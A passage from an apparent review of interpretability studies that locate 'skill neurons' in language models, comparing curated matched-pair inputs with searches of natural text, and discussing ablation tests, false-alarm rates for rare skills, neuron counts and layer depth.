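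This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it makes the same contribution in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact, so a neuron can be easy to interpret without being important by itself.

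The neuron for "John" has one job, which is to promote a word. The Colorado neuron is about a topic, and Cammarata describes another that tracks the satisfaction of finding a bargain that works better than the expensive alternative. None of these jobs is a skill such as adding or making a verb agree. Most of the neuron groups in natural text likewise dealt with phrases or single tokens. Even if Cammarata's 90% figure held for every model, the share of neurons that carry a skill could be much lower.

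Neurons that do take part in a skill can be hard to describe from the texts that activate them most. Consider an addition neuron with a period of 5 that is most active when the sum is 2, 7, 12, 17 or 22. Its strongest passages might include "3 + 4 =", "9 + 8 =" and a question about the time four hours after 18:00. A describer would probably write "arithmetic", and the simulator would then wrongly predict a high activation for "3 + 5 =". A better description would say that the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The neuron would then have one precise job, but adding two numbers would also require neurons with other periods.

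The dispute matters more for specificity. If a neuron has two unrelated jobs, ablating it to disable one skill will also damage something unrelated, and there may be no choice of neurons that avoids this. If its jobs are all related, the side effects should be confined to similar text. A study could measure this directly by ablating neurons that have a single mode and comparing the rise in loss on text that fits their descriptions with the rise on all other text.

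## Curated and natural inputs compared

Some researchers look for skill neurons using sentence pairs that differ in one word, while others use millions of passages of natural text. The table compares seven studies, and its last column lists what the researchers tested by perturbing or ablating neurons.

| Study | Model | Input | Who named the skill, and when | Score | Baseline | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
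| Wang and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | labelled reviews, tweets, articles and sentence pairs | researchers, before the search | predictivity | random neurons, random model | necessity, specificity, sufficiency in part |
| Gurnee and colleagues | seven Pythia models | labelled tokens and passages | researchers, before | F1 of a sparse probe | random neurons | necessity and specificity, for a few neurons |
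| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | GPT-4's questions, templates, benchmark sums | researchers, before (after, for the last-digit shortcut) | correlation | none | none |
| *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* | six models (24B to 123B) | matched pairs | researchers, before | attribution patching | other domains' neurons, GPT-2 | necessity, specificity |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B) | templated sentences, paired or single | researchers, before | RelP | SAE features and other units | necessity, sufficiency |
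| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B) | templated questions | researchers, before | share of output weights in the directions for the sum | chance accuracy | necessity, sufficiency within one layer |
| Shilov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B) | about 95% ordinary text | a language model, after | activation × gradient | shuffled groups | necessity, sufficiency within chosen layers |

Most studies that use different inputs also use different models and scores, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the input. The three studies of Llama 3.1 are the easiest to compare, but each team ranked neurons in its own way, and none tested specificity.

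Curated and natural inputs also overlap. People wrote the film reviews and tweets in the 2022 study for their own reasons, and these texts vary in subject and length, but the question put to the model was narrow.

### What matched inputs control

Researchers can use matched pairs to hold constant much of what varies in ordinary text. The MIT researchers discarded every pair whose two versions had different numbers of tokens, so when they swapped a neuron's activation between versions, both values came from the same position in the text. The models' average accuracy was also similar in all four domains, between 81% and 85%, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain why the models use different neurons for different domains.

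Curated questions also let researchers predict the exact wrong answer an intervention should cause, which they usually can't do for a sentence from a web page. For example, four months after March is July, the seventh month. Feucht and colleagues changed the vector in layer 18 so that it encoded 6 instead of 7, which should make the model answer "June". Averaged over many questions, such changes moved probability to the predicted answers. But the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the model's own, and the method largely failed on some questions, such as three months after January.

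The drawback of this control is that results can reflect the template's wording rather than the skill. Llama answered 81.3% of month questions correctly in the standard wording, but only 18.8% when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, although both wordings require the same addition. Setting the 28 addition neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points in the standard wording and by less than 6 in the pregnancy question, where accuracy was already close to chance. Researchers who had tried only the pregnancy question might have concluded that the neurons hardly matter.

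The wording of a question can change how the neurons appear to work. In plain sums, all 28 neurons receive both numbers through both sets of input weights. In questions about hours, months and weekdays, most of them receive one number through each set.

Templates also reflect their authors' assumptions. Feucht and colleagues found that the model's sums for weekdays made sense only if Monday counted as 5. If they had assumed that Monday was day 1, the sums would have looked wrong, and they might have missed that the model was adding.

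New examples from the same template do not solve this problem. Arora and colleagues tested their verb-agreement neurons on new pairs, but these had the same structure as the pairs used for selection. The test shows that the neurons work for other nouns but not whether they work for other constructions.

### What else varies in natural text

Predicting natural text requires skills that nobody would think to test. For example, Shilov and colleagues found eight neurons in the first two layers that detect the adverb ending -ly. After "two independent normally", the intact model predicts "distributed", but without these neurons it predicts "variables", as if the last word were "normal".

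But natural text also mixes skills. The MIT researchers give the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which may depend on deduction, understanding a suspect's motives, and judging whether a bullet could have come through the window. A neuron that matters for this word could be involved in any of these skills.

Topic causes similar confusion. Sums are more common on pages about mathematics, so a neuron that responds to mathematical vocabulary will correlate with addition. Researchers can check for this by comparing sums on different topics with other sentences on the same topics. When Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify their groups, they told it to look at how ablation changed the predictions and to ignore the topic. This helps name a group correctly, but topic still influences which groups the search finds.

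Position also matters because a model can copy a name only after the name has appeared, so copying is more common later in a text. Suppose copying happens at 1% of the first 100 tokens and 5% of later ones. A neuron that responds only to position, becoming active after token 100, would then seem related to copying, because copying is five times as common where the neuron is active. Text length causes the same problem, since only long texts have late tokens. Comparing tokens at similar positions would expose a neuron that responds only to position.

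A prompt's difficulty can affect the causal tests. Suppose ablating a group divides the odds of the expected token by 12 and leaves the proportions among all other tokens unchanged. If the intact model gave the expected token a probability of 70%, the KL divergence is 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues used for necessity. The divergence is only 0.08 if that probability was 99%, and 0.15 if it was 10%. The group has the same effect on the odds in all three cases but passes the test only in the first. The share of prompts that neuron groups explain therefore depends partly on how predictable the prompts are.

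A model may also recite a memorised passage without using the skill. Shilov and colleagues added famous texts to their search, choosing places where the model predicted the next word with over 90% confidence given the full context but failed given only 12 tokens. They left this set out of the final test prompts. Ordinary web pages can still contain well-known quotations, so researchers studying grammar on them should check whether the model has memorised the sentence.

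### Rare skills and false alarms

Most skills are rare in ordinary text, which changes what we can infer from a neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron is active on 95% of inputs that use a skill and 1% of all others. The table compares a balanced test set with ordinary text in which one input in 1,000 uses the skill.

| | Balanced test set | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that use the skill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
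| Other inputs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Active on inputs that use the skill | 950 | 950 |
| Active on other inputs | 10 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 950 / 960 = 99.0% | 950 / 10,940 = 8.7% |

The neuron is the same in both columns, but in ordinary text, only about 9% of the passages on which it is active contain the skill. The neuron is still informative, because the skill is 87 times as common in these passages as in the text overall.

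The neuron's correlation with the skill also changes. If activity counts as 1 and inactivity as 0, the correlation is 0.94 on the balanced set and 0.29 in ordinary text. A low correlation in natural text therefore doesn't necessarily mean the neuron is worse, even if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Accuracy is of little use in ordinary text, because treating the neuron's activity as a yes-or-no answer is 99.0% accurate, while always answering "no" is 99.9% accurate.

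A small test set can't rule out a harmful rate of false alarms. If a neuron stays inactive on all 1,000 inputs without the skill, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, its precision in ordinary text would be only 24%. To reach 99% precision, the neuron could be active on at most about one in 100,000 inputs without the skill.

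The group for words after "an" shows that such low rates are possible. It passed all three causal tests on only about 60 prompts that did not end in "an", or about seven false alarms per million prompts. But passing three causal tests is much harder than being active, so single neurons chosen by an activation threshold will usually have more false alarms. Checking whether a prompt ends in "an" is also easy, whereas spatial reasoning would require labeling a very large amount of text or finding a reliable way to label it automatically.

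### Combining the two

Researchers can get the benefits of both kinds of input by searching natural text, testing what they find on matched pairs, then returning to fresh natural text.

One of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found would suit this approach, because the search on natural text has already identified the neurons and provided a guess about their function. The group has 21 neurons in nine layers and helps the model choose the ending of an ordinal number. After "Last updated date: 22", the intact model predicts "nd", but without the group it predicts "th".

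Researchers could make matched pairs by changing only 22 to 24. Replacing the group's activations on 22 with those on 24 should then change the suffix from "nd" to "th". A pair with 22 and 12 would test whether the group implements the whole rule, because 12 also ends in 2 but takes "th". To test specificity, researchers could ablate the group on pairs for other skills, such as addition and verb agreement.

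Researchers would then need new natural text with dates, street names and rankings. They should select passages by the number before the ending, because selecting only passages where the neurons are active would exclude cases in which the model chooses the ending without the group. They should also test the group on text without ordinals and keep all thresholds from the earlier steps.

None of the seven studies included the whole sequence. Shilov and colleagues came closest by searching natural text and testing their groups on fresh prompts. The groups explained 10.2% of the prompts used for the search and 10.3% of the fresh ones, so they were not merely fitted to the search prompts. The researchers did not test the groups on matched pairs, and they used templated questions only to check their score.

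Arora and colleagues used curated text throughout, even when they selected neurons without pairs, and so did the MIT researchers. Feucht and colleagues also tried new wordings, but wrote these themselves. Gurnee and colleagues started from labelled examples and then examined some of their neurons on a wider range of text. Zhao and colleagues noticed the last-digit shortcut only after selecting a neuron, but then checked it on the same arithmetic questions.

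The two approaches also solve different problems. Arora and colleagues note that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and call for better ways to group them. Community detection on natural text is one way to form such groups, and matched pairs could show what each group contributes. Shilov and colleagues found that the groups depend on the data used to build the graph, so researchers would need to repeat the search on other text.

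### How many neurons, and where

The studies' neuron counts are hard to compare because their scope, counting methods and standards differ. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for verb agreement, while Shilov and colleagues found nine that help choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Arora and colleagues counted a neuron again for each token position where it mattered, and they covered all 32 layers and several sentence structures. The nine neurons concern one construction, one position and nine layers. Arora and colleagues also looked for nearly perfect faithfulness, whereas a group of neurons could pass Shilov and colleagues' sufficiency test even if the expected words lost up to 18% of their probability.

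For addition, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer, and Shilov and colleagues found a group of eight in two layers. The size of the numbers may explain part of this difference. Feucht and colleagues found only 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays using the same selection rule. The addition neurons missing from these smaller sets have long periods, which matter mainly for large numbers. Sums in ordinary text may often be small, in which case fewer neurons would be enough.

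Other numbers follow from the researchers' settings. The MIT researchers selected 0.1% of neurons per task, and Shilov and colleagues kept five neurons per layer and prompt. These settings determine how many neurons a study reports, but the ablations can still show how much effect those neurons have.

Results from curated and natural inputs agree more about depth. In Llama 3.1, the number of months to add reaches the last token at around layer 15, and the neurons in layer 18 combine it with the starting month. In natural text, the neurons for retrieval and computation are most common in layers 17 to 22. Simpler functions can appear much earlier. Neurons that complete parts of words are most common in the first layer, with a smaller peak around layers 15 to 17.

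The results for language differ slightly. The MIT researchers found language neurons in both early and later layers, while Shilov and colleagues found that grammar neurons are concentrated from layer 18 onwards. The MIT plot uses a logarithmic scale, which makes small numbers of early neurons easy to see. Both teams scored neurons only at the last token, so they probably missed many that process earlier words. Arora and colleagues avoid this limit by scoring neurons at every token position.

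### How widely neurons are reused

Studies with curated inputs tend to find neurons for broad skills, while the search of natural text found mostly neurons for phrases and single words. The choice of input explains much of this difference. Researchers who write questions about months and hours have already decided that the questions share a skill. In natural text, common phrases occur so often that a search based on frequency will find many of them.

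Reuse of neurons is also easier to detect in the MIT study, because the same neuron could appear on the lists for several tasks. In the search of natural text, each neuron belonged to only one group at each setting.

Curated and natural inputs both provide evidence of reuse. With γ = 256, ten of the thousands of groups from natural text covered about 1.5% of prompts, roughly a quarter of the share covered by all groups at that setting. In the MIT study, the pattern of overlap between tasks was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. The groups from natural text come from a single model, so they have not been compared across models in this way.

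Wang and colleagues also found a sign that different tasks reuse the same skill neurons. A soft prompt trained for one task sometimes works on another, and earlier researchers had tried to predict when by comparing which neurons the two tasks' prompts activate. The correlation between this overlap and how well the prompts transferred was 0.53 when Wang and colleagues counted all neurons, and 0.71 when they counted only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task. Overlap among skill neurons is therefore a better indicator of which tasks are related than overlap among all neurons, though this result comes from seven labelled tasks and one small model.
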